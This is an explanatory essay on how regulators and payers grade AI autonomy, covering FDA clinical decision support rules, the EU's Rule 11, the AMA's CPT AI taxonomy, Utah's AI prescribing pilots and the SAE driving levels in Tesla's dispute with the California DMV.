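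Automation bias also makes the independent-review criterion harder to defend. If clinicians tend to accept what a computer suggests, they may not check it even when they can. The FDA says developers may "in some cases" need to test usability, but it does not require evidence that clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

### Three products under the four criteria

The criteria give a clear answer for some products and almost none for others. The table applies the 2026 guidance to a drug-interaction alert, a score for the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, and a language model that summarises a patient's record and proposes one diagnosis. It assumes the developer sells the language model to doctors for this purpose.

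| Criterion | Drug-interaction alert | 24-hour risk score | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Passes, because it uses drug names and the patient's record | Passes, because it uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a laboratory result | Passes if it reads only text, but fails if it interprets scans or heart traces |
| Information | Passes, because it relies on approved drug labels | Passes | Passes for the record, but the developer may struggle to identify the medical sources behind the diagnosis |
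| Support | Passes, because the FDA accepts alerts of this kind | Fails, because it gives a specific output | Fails, although the FDA may not enforce if only one diagnosis is appropriate |
| Independent review | Passes if the clinician can open the source | Fails, because there is too little time | Uncertain |
| Likely result | Not a device | Device | Device, with enforcement uncertain |

Every version of the FDA's guidance since 2017 has left the drug alert unregulated. This is sensible, because a pharmacist can look up the interaction in a minute. But it's hard to reconcile with the rule against directing a clinician, because one of the FDA's accepted examples notifies the clinician that a patient with asthma should not receive a certain type of beta-blocker.

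Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin is not a device, but software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote is a device, because it gives a specific answer for an urgent decision.

The FDA's treatment of a risk score can depend on the period the score covers. The agency does not intend to enforce device law against a score that predicts "future" cardiovascular events from the same four inputs, but it applies full oversight if the score covers the next 24 hours. It also exercises enforcement discretion for a forecast of death within 90 days of a lung transplant. These examples do not establish how the FDA would treat a score for the next seven or 30 days, and Gonzalez and Newberger say it is unclear what time frame would be safe. Cooley describes the 24 hours as the time in which a clinician must respond, but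 in the FDA's example it is the period that the score predicts.

The language model raises a different problem because its legal status could vary from patient to patient. The FDA would allow software to give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". One diagnosis is appropriate for a textbook case of shingles, but the same software should probably offer several for a patient with fatigue and weight loss. A developer could train the model to make this distinction, but the product's legal status would then depend on how well the model estimates its own uncertainty.

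The FDA is clearer about a similar product. It exercises enforcement discretion over software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report, including a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, for the radiologist to revise and finalise. Covington takes this as a sign that the agency is open to documentation tools. The discretion does not apply if the software analyses the image itself, or if nobody can trace its diagnosis to well-understood and accepted sources.

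### What a clinician would need to check a language model

The FDA recommends that a developer meet the independent-review criterion by disclosing the software's intended users and patients, its inputs, its general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. For each patient, the software should also show relevant facts and any missing information. The guidance illustrates the importance of this information with two example programs, both of which search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient.

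| | Chemotherapy software | Depression software |
|---|---|---|
| Shows which patient information it used | Yes | Yes |
| Gives access to the full study reports | Yes | No |
| Identifies the studies that best match the patient | Yes | No |
| Shows warnings from drug labels | Yes | No |
| Result | Not a device | Device |

The developer of the depression software could make it unregulated by adding documents and links. This would be a legitimate change, because the additions would give a psychiatrist something to check. But the ranking could be just as wrong as before, and the FDA would no longer review the software.

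When software uses a language model, the word "basis" becomes ambiguous. It could mean the medical evidence for a diagnosis or how the model reached it. A clinician can often check the evidence, but nobody can follow the billions of calculations inside a large model at a patient's bedside, and the FDA doesn't ask for this. Its guidance lists AI as one of the methods that a developer may summarise, and contains almost nothing else about AI.

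Suppose a patient's record has 300 pages, and the model writes a one-page summary, proposes a diagnosis and cites ten passages. A doctor who spends a minute on each passage can confirm in ten minutes that the model did not invent them. Confirming that the model left out nothing important would take five hours at a minute a page, because the doctor would have to read the whole record, which is the work the hospital bought the software to avoid.

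An explanation on the screen therefore helps, but it isn't enough by itself. The model generates the explanation as it generates the diagnosis, so the text may be a persuasive argument without being an accurate account of what influenced the answer. A doctor can still test the argument against the record and the guidelines, as they would test a colleague's. For this they would need at least:

- links to the findings that support the diagnosis
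- the findings that count against it, and the alternatives
- the guideline or study that connects the findings to the diagnosis
- the model's error rates for similar patients, including how often it omits important facts
- enough time and expertise to use all this

The error rates matter because they cover mistakes the doctor cannot see in a single case. They also show the limit of independent review. A doctor who accepts a summary because the model rarely omits anything is relying on the model's record rather than their own check. That may be reasonable, but the criterion is supposed to exclude software that clinicians primarily rely on.

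Under the strict test of 2017, an opaque model could have passed if public guidelines supported its answer, because a specialist with the full record might well have reached the same diagnosis alone. A model that had learned to recognise a disease from subtle combinations of symptoms would have failed, even if it were more accurate than the specialist. Requiring independent review therefore favours software that tells clinicians what they could have worked out themselves over software that would add most to their knowledge.

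Critics have mostly complained that the criterion is too demanding. Gonzalez and Newberger call the disclosure requirements in the 2022 guidance "virtually impossible to meet", particularly for companies that want to protect their algorithms. In the 2026 version, the FDA asks for a summary at a suitable level of detail and warns against information overload. A shorter summary is easier to use but gives the clinician less to check. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the change but worry that software offering risk scores or likely diagnoses could harm patients if nobody has validated it properly. Covington notes that the FDA still has no answer for tools that rely on new kinds of data or proprietary algorithms.

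One way around the problem is to keep the language model out of the medical decision. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc as a medical device. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) describes it as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol. A clinician can read a fixed protocol and predict what it will recommend, which is not possible with a large model.

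### Grading software by risk

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a framework that sorts software into four categories according to how significant the software's information is to a decision and how serious the patient's condition is. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Overhauls Its Draft Guidance on Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software* (2019) sets out the categories, from I (low impact) to IV (very high impact).

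| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Assessors using this table can still disagree about whether a proposed diagnosis "drives" a decision or only "informs" it. But a mistake moves the software by one category at most, whereas under the US criteria the same disagreement can determine whether the software is a device at all. The framework lets each country attach its own legal duties to the categories.

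The European Union also grades software, under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation. As adopted in 2017, the rule puts software in class IIa if it provides information used to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Makers of class I software can generally certify it themselves, but an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess software in class IIa or above.

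| Software | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alert | Not a device | Device, class IIa or higher |
| Long-term cardiovascular risk score | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce | Device, class IIa or higher |
| 24-hour cardiovascular risk score | Device under FDA oversight | Device, probably class IIb or III |
| Language model that proposes one diagnosis | Device, with enforcement uncertain | Device, with a class that depends on the diseases it covers |

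The contrast is clearest for drug-interaction alerts. On 7 December 2017, in a case about French prescribing software, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a function that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions is a medical device. The next day, the FDA issued the draft guidance that put such alerts outside its definition of a device.

US and EU law both start from the maker's intended purpose, but US law then treats a clinician's ability to check the software as a reason to exclude it. The EU's Rule 11 has no such exception. It still covers the drug alert when a doctor understands it and has time to look up the interaction, because the alert informs a decision about treatment.

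The European rule avoids the question of whether a clinician can check a language model, but it requires outside assessment even for simple tools that a pharmacist could verify from a reference book. Assessors also have to decide which harms are realistic enough to count, which can be hard because almost any wrong diagnosis could kill someone in unusual circumstances.

### The FDA's proposed grid for generative AI

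The FDA considered a similar grid in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. One axis is how independently the software acts, from giving general information to acting on its own, and the other is the harm a wrong output could cause. In examples that Innolitics takes from the paper, advising hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high, although the software only provides information in both cases.

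The paper treats the difference between informing and directing as a continuum, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Advice can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make it less directive. A chatbot can also begin with general information and become directive several questions later, so a regulator who looked only at its first answer would misjudge it.

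Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether software is riskier when its users lack the clinical knowledge to evaluate an output, an idea that appears consistent with the Cures Act's independent-review criterion. On this view, the same explanation might be enough for a cardiologist but not for a general practitioner, and perhaps never for a patient. The current guidance defines "health care professional" broadly enough to include social workers and technologists, so a developer's choice of intended user can matter as much as the explanation.

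The paper is not guidance and leaves existing policy on decision support unchanged. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks the FDA not to place software on the grid if it falls outside the statutory definition of a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper does not explain how to tell which functions fall outside that definition. Unless Congress changes the law, the FDA would have to apply the four criteria to a language model before placing it on the grid.

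## Grades of autonomy in medical payment and prescribing

The grid that the FDA is considering for generative AI would sort software into several grades, as American medical billing already does. US doctors bill insurers using Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a code set that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. Since 2022, an appendix to CPT has classified medical software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous.

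### Three classes and three levels

The panel that edits the codes revised the definitions in May 2026. The table compares the definitions from the 2025 code book, as given in AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, with the revised ones in AMA's *CPT Appendix S*.

| Class | 2025 code book | Revision of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects clinically relevant data without analysis or conclusions. A physician must interpret and report. | Provides clinically relevant data without deriving a score, index or classification, and without an interpretation. A physician must interpret and report. |
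| Augmentative | Analyses or quantifies data to give clinically meaningful output. A physician must interpret and report. | Derives a score, index or classification that differs in kind from the input and contributes to the patient's management, but draws no independent conclusion. |
| Autonomous | Interprets data and independently reaches clinically meaningful conclusions, with no physician involved at the time. | Does the same, and should also establish a definitive diagnosis, or recommend or start specific treatment or other management. |

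The AMA's word "augmentative" describes the software's output, not its effect on the value of a physician's work.

The autonomous class has three levels, which depend on what a physician has to do.

| Level | What the software does | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| I | Recommends a diagnosis or treatment | Must accept or reject the recommendation |
| II | Prepares an action and gives notice of it | Can cancel the action before it happens |
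| III | Starts the action automatically | Oversees the results and can intervene |

Level I works like the gate in the insurance example, since nothing happens until a physician acts. The AMA therefore calls some software autonomous even though a person must approve every action. Levels II and III work like the switch. The AMA sorts software into the three classes by its kind of output and into the three levels by the physician's role.

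According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, applicants and reviewers had been unsure where the boundaries lay, particularly between assistive and augmentative software. That boundary now depends on whether a program derives a score, which is a simpler test. The revision also lets assistive software, the lowest class, use phrases such as "likelihood of" and "risk for". But the 2025 book gave "likelihood of pathophysiology" as an example of a conclusion by autonomous software, the highest class. The 2025 book's example of assistive software was a risk assessment for heart problems based on an electrocardiogram. If that software reports a numerical score, the new wording seems to make it augmentative.

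A service's class affects payment by identifying whose work the code describes, though each insurer decides what to pay for that code. With assistive software, a physician still interprets the result, and the insurer usually pays for that already. The software is an extra cost for the clinic unless it has its own code. An autonomous service needs no physician to interpret the result, so a clinic without a specialist can bill for it. HLC's *A changing paradigm of procedure coding for software-based services* credits the codes with helping many early AI services win Medicare payment, and reports that the committee behind the revision proposed a separate coding framework for AI services.

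Autonomy does not guarantee payment. Discoveries in Health Policy (2022) found that Medicare listed a code for autonomous classification of bone mass and fractures as "not payable" in hospital outpatient care. The number of codes with an AI class has grown from one in 2021 to 43, but most are temporary codes for gathering evidence. The AI codes the panel added for 2025 were all temporary and augmentative, according to the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services*.

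### A retinal test with no eye doctor

The AMA's example of an autonomous service is a retinal test. LumineticsCore, first sold as IDx-DR, looks for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient should repeat the test in 12 months. Nobody at the clinic needs to know how to read the photographs. The FDA authorised the test in April 2018.

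Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) describe the main trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of retinal imaging and received four hours of training. An expert reading centre separately graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and 819 participants had complete results from both the AI system and the reading centre.

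The software detected 87.2% of the people with more than mild disease, against a target of 85%, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, against a target of 82.5%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 200 have more than mild disease, it would detect about 174, miss 26 and wrongly refer 74 others to a specialist. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could be somewhat below the target.

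The trial's design matters as much as its results because it tested the software with the staff who would use it and without a specialist to catch its mistakes. A study with eye doctors using the software might have produced better figures, but it would not have shown that the software is safe to use without them.

The test has its own billing code, 92229, for retinal imaging with "autonomous analysis and report". Code 92228 covers retinal images that a physician interprets remotely. Medicare's fee includes an amount for the physician's work under 92228 but not under 92229.

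Suppose an eye specialist uses software that marks the same damage in the same kind of photograph, but still reads the image and bills for doing so. Under the 2026 wording, the software is assistive if it only marks suspicious spots, augmentative if it also grades the severity of the disease, and autonomous if it recommends which patients a clinic should refer. One algorithm could produce all three reports, so a maker could change the software's class by changing what it reports. The AMA guards against this mainly by requiring autonomous recommendations to have "demonstrated validity". A trial in which specialists read every image would not be good evidence for a product that works without them.

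Liability is another protection. The AMA's policy is that developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore, accepts liability for the test's performance when clinics use it as directed and carries malpractice insurance. This is fair, because a family doctor who can't read a retinal image cannot tell when the software is wrong. It also makes it expensive for a maker to claim autonomy for a product it does not trust. By contrast, a specialist who uses software as a reading aid remains responsible for the diagnosis.

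### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah grades AI systems by how closely physicians supervise them, and loosens the supervision as results come in. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for a company that wants to test AI, if the agency that enforces those rules agrees.

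The earlier pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions. A patient proves their identity, photographs the bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. The system can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, at $4 per renewal. It may not prescribe anything new, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids.

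In October 2026 Utah went further and let Nolla Health's AI issue initial prescriptions for acne. The system uses facial photographs and a medical questionnaire to choose among preapproved treatments. It prescribes only topical products, such as creams, and only to adults without severe acne. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

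| Supervision | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients, later changed to the first 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | First 100 patients |
| The AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| The AI issues prescriptions and a physician checks a sample | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Weekly sample |

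The Doctronic stages come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed even though it is titled a draft. The change to the first stage appears in the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Accounts of the acne pilot differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a second stage of 500 patients with daily reviews. In the state's general description of such pilots, two physicians approve each prescription at first, followed by weekly reviews and then monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. A patient would have to read the signed agreement to find out whether a doctor would see their prescription before the pharmacist did.

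On the AMA's scale, a prescribing system starts at Level I and moves to roughly Level III when it enters the second stage. The software need not change during this transition. This classification line is unusual because a system crosses it by building up a record, and only with the state's permission.

Every prescription also carries a licensed physician's name, which the state presents as a guarantee that someone is accountable. But under the Doctronic agreement, Utah's licensing division will not enforce its professional conduct rules against a physician just for being the named prescriber, as long as that physician does not deal directly with the patient or another provider. Patients can still sue, and the company must follow the agreement. In the later stages, however, the division does not take the name on a renewal to mean that a physician made the decision.

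### What the stages measure

The main measure is how often physicians agree with the AI. In the first five months of the Doctronic pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Applied to 1,000 requests, the published percentages give these results:

| Outcome | Number |
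|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal and the first physician agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, the first physician wants more information and a second physician approves | 43 |
| AI recommends renewal and neither physician approves | 22 |
| AI passes the case to a physician, who agrees with that choice | 193 |
| AI passes the case to a physician, who considers it too cautious | 87 |

Doctronic's headline figure of 97% agreement counts a renewal as correct if either of two physicians approved it. The first physician agreed only 91% of the time. The second reviewed only the cases the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The state describes its newer pilots as requiring at least 95% agreement before physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance. A system with Doctronic's results would meet that threshold if either physician's approval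 counted, but not if only the first physician's did.

Physicians also disagree with each other, so 100% agreement between an AI and physicians is not a realistic standard. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sensibly asks companies to report how often the AI disagrees with humans, alongside a measured rate of disagreement between humans.

A more serious limitation is that the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine, the physician could agree with the AI and both be wrong. Researchers quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) note that public documents do not show whether the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some of the listed drugs, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, require blood tests for safe use.

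The stages are also too small to detect rare harm. If a system makes no dangerous mistakes in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 prescriptions with no dangerous mistakes, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The newer pilots must also not miss any "hard stops", the rules that force the system to hand a patient to a human, for example because the patient is pregnant. Only patients who should trigger a hard stop can test these rules, so if there are five such patients among the first 100, the first stage tests the hard stops only five times.

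Sampling in the last stage is an even weaker check. If a system issues 1,000 renewals a month, one of them is dangerous, and a physician checks 10%, there is a 90% chance that the physician never sees the dangerous one. The state would then depend on a pharmacist or patient to report it.

The state has ways to reduce a system's autonomy. In the newer pilots, a company must report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours, after which physicians go back to approving every prescription. Missing a benchmark only stops the system from advancing. The older Doctronic agreement names its benchmarks but doesn't set passing scores or specify an agreement rate that would return the system to the previous stage. The state can end that agreement at any time, but that would be a disproportionate response to a small decline in performance.

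Later figures are less favourable than the early ones. From January to September, the AI completed renewals for fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or at most 26%, according to state data that KUER published and Nonalgorithmic summarises. The early figure of 72% must therefore leave out many requests that never reached a clinical decision. In 13 of the renewals under review, both physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up more than 2% of them. The company reports no adverse events.

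Doctors' organisations object to the move towards autonomy as well as the results. In a letter of 20 April 2026 signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) refused the next day, because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answered the immediate safety concern but not the objection to ending such review later. The American College of Physicians (ACP) opposes renewals without a physician's review at the time, since a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

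### Laws that reserve the decision to a person

Some legislatures have rejected grades of autonomy and reserved certain decisions for people. Illinois has done this for therapy, and California for health insurance. A bill in Congress would instead allow AI systems to prescribe drugs.

| Law | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic communication with clients or detect their emotions. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. | In force since August 2025 |
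| California, Physicians Make Decisions Act | An insurer's AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional may decide what is medically necessary. | In force since January 2025 |
| Federal bill, Healthy Technology Act of 2025 | AI could count as a practitioner who may prescribe a drug, if a state statute authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the technology. | Introduced in January 2025, not law |

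The Illinois act lets therapists use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, and for other support such as preparing notes, if they remain responsible for it. Clients must consent before a therapist uses AI on a recorded or transcribed session. As with the insurer's clerk, a record of approvals would not show whether the therapist had read the drafts. The act also does not cover self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A company therefore has a reason to avoid calling its supportive chatbot therapy, even if users treat it as a therapist.

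California requires more than a professional's signature. The professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, though the law sets no minimum time for this. The law is less clear about approvals than refusals, because its ban on decisions by AI covers only denials, delays and changes, while its sentence about who decides covers any determination of medical necessity. If insurers may approve care automatically, the rule protects patients where a mistake would hurt them most and lets insurers approve easy cases quickly. That would be a reasonable policy, but the statute could have stated it more plainly.

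The federal bill would require permission from both a state and the FDA. Utah's temporary agreements might not meet the state condition, because they suspend enforcement of rules and no Utah statute says AI may prescribe. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that state sandboxes cannot waive federal requirements, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The system analyses images and deals directly with patients, either of which would keep it outside the exclusion for software that a clinician can check. But the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal pilot, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

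### Grades and the incentive to claim autonomy

Grades work better than one line when each grade has its own duties and a wrong classification moves a product only one step. Utah's stages come closest to this, because each one sets how much a physician must check. But the public can't easily tell which stage applies to a given prescription, or how strong the evidence was for moving to that stage. The AMA's classes are less useful as a measure of risk, because a score that doctors always follow is in a lower class than a Level I recommendation that they often reject, even though the score can affect patients more. More grades also mean more boundaries to dispute, and the AMA had to redraw its own after four years.

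Payment can give makers a reason to claim more autonomy. Clinics without a specialist can use a service that needs no physician, and a separate code lets them bill for it. But augmentative software can also get its own code, and an insurer may pay nothing for autonomous software. The step from assistive to augmentative may therefore be worth more to many makers than the step to autonomous. This could be one reason applicants found the boundary between assistive and augmentative so troublesome.

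US device law favours assistive software, but only for some products. A maker of software that works from text can avoid FDA review by leaving the decision to a clinician who can check the advice. A maker of retinal software cannot, because its product analyses images. Payment gives that maker a reason to choose autonomy, while liability and the cost of a trial without specialists discourage it.

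Doctronic's proposal to Utah shows both incentives. It describes prescription renewals as "repetitive administrative tasks" that could justify lighter regulation, and supports its case with a study by Doctronic's own staff, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*. The company carries malpractice insurance, but according to researchers cited by Nonalgorithmic, its terms of service cap damages, require individual arbitration and deny that a physician–patient relationship exists. Utah now says companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

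Agencies could use these opposite incentives as a check by comparing a maker's two applications, which would take little effort. A maker that tells the FDA that clinicians review its software's advice should have difficulty telling the AMA's panel that the same software reaches its conclusions independently. The maker could still avoid the contradiction by selling two versions of the program.

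## Who is driving: driver assistance and self-driving

Car makers also describe the same product differently to different audiences. In 2020 Tesla told California officials that its new software only assisted the driver, while marketing it as "Full Self-Driving". These descriptions should be easier to check for cars than for medical software, because driving is a single familiar task and traffic law has always required identifying the driver.

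Many laws take their terms from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels. The standard is voluntary, but legislatures and agencies attach legal duties to its levels.

### The driving task and who must take over

The levels depend on who performs the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It doesn't include choosing the destination, so a passenger who tells a taxi where to go is not driving it.

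A system's "operational design domain" is the set of conditions its maker designed it for, such as motorways in good weather. If the system fails or leaves those conditions, someone or something has to resume driving or bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers call this the fallback.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Any |
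| 1 | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could cope |

A system's level depends only on the sustained driving it does. A delivery van's automatic emergency braking is at Level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. A higher level also doesn't mean more advanced technology. A Level 3 car that handles mixed traffic in bad weather is much harder to build than the Level 4 airport shuttles that have run on enclosed tracks for decades.

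The main legal distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver must supervise constantly because the system cannot recognise some events. A Level 3 user may stop watching the road but must respond to a request to intervene. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can notice without watching it.

It is sensible to draw the line between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 driver who misses a cyclist has failed at their own part of the task, but it would be unfair to treat a Level 3 user as a careless driver for the same mistake, because they were doing what the maker had told them they could do.

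Level 2 is nevertheless an unusual kind of assistive system because, unlike the insurer's clerk, the driver doesn't approve each action before it happens. The car keeps steering unless the driver intervenes. The law still treats the human as the one driving because they are supposed to be watching all the time.

Level 3 has its own boundary problem, which is how long the person has to take over when the system asks. SAE International expects the system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after asking. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping generally gives the person ten seconds before the car begins an emergency stop. S&P Global Mobility reports that uncertainty about the handover has led many carmakers to avoid Level 3 and settle on "L2+". SAE's standard has no such level and rejects fractional ones.

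### A level that the maker assigns

A system's maker assigns its level, which expresses how the maker intends the person and the system to share the driving. According to SAE International, no set of tests can conclusively establish the level. Poor performance doesn't automatically change it. A Level 3 user who falls asleep is still responsible for the fallback, and a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it.

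A maker could therefore install the same cameras, computer and driving software in two cars and sell one as driver assistance and the other as self-driving. In the manuals, the maker would tell the first car's owner to watch the road and allow the second's to read until an alarm sounded. The second car would need a dependable alarm and a way to prevent use outside its design conditions, and its maker would need good evidence that nobody had to watch the road. But an inspector could not determine the level of automation from the hardware alone.

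Tesla's ride services came close to this in 2025. In Austin, Tesla put an employee in the front passenger seat and reported crashes to the federal government as automated-system crashes. In the San Francisco Bay Area, it used closely related software as a driver-assistance feature, with an employee supervising from behind the wheel.

US federal policy accepted self-classification early on. Under guidance issued in 2016, makers determined their vehicles' level of automation, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, told them if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. Intended purpose plays a similar role in medical device law, except that a maker of driving software can avoid the stricter class by claiming less for its product, even if the product does nearly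 all the driving.

### What Tesla told California

California requires permits for vehicles at Level 3 or above, so Tesla had a reason to stay at Level 2. In November 2020 it told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that its city-driving software could not recognise or respond to hazards such as road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones. In December it added that even the full release would "continue to be an SAE Level 2" feature, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021).

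Critics took this as an admission that the product would never drive itself. Ars Technica considered that reading a little unfair, because Tesla did plan more advanced software. In the same letter, which Electrek quotes at length, Tesla promised to obtain any required permits before releasing features at Level 3 or above.

Officials asked again in a call on 9 March 2021. According to notes released by the California DMV (2021), the pilot had 824 vehicles, 753 of them driven by employees, and they had covered just over 153,000 miles. Tesla's representatives said that the software was "firmly in L2", that a higher level would require about one or two million miles per driver interaction, and that Elon Musk's tweet about reaching Level 5 that year did not match engineering reality.

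Even if no driver had ever intervened, the pilot had covered less than a sixth of the shorter distance. Tesla also explained the level as something a system reaches by performing well, whereas under the standard it depends on the maker's design intent. The two are compatible if a maker declares a higher level only once it has the evidence, but the standard sets no mileage at which the maker must do so.

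Tesla described the design differently to customers. From May 2021, its website said the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". If design intent determines the level, this description suggests Level 4 or 5, while the letters to the DMV suggest Level 2. An official relying on Tesla's stated intent would have had to decide which statement to accept.

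### The dispute over the names

The DMV resolved the conflict by accepting the letters and challenging the advertising. It argued that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" represented the cars as autonomous when they were not. According to the complaint, as reported in The Drive's *Tesla Falsely Advertises Autopilot Full Self Driving Tech California DMV*, Tesla's disclaimers contradicted the names but did not cure the violation.

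Tesla replied that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that they did not make the car autonomous. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reports that Tesla also complained that the DMV had called no consumer witnesses and had relied almost entirely on one law professor. Tesla's criticism about the lack of consumer evidence is reasonable, since the case was about what people would believe. But a warning at the point of sale may come too late to correct the impression a feature's name has made.

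An administrative law judge sided with the DMV after a five-day hearing in July 2025. The judge wrote that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that the DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension. The DMV also gave Tesla 60 days to fix its marketing before the dealer suspension took effect.

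Tesla avoided the suspension. It had already changed one product name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and by 17 February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Konnath's *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (2026) reports that Tesla has nevertheless asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order.

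Buyers have had less success so far. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of Californians sue Tesla together over its claims about self-driving hardware. The court held that the buyers could not show they had all seen the claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). It did not decide whether the claims were false. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider (Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

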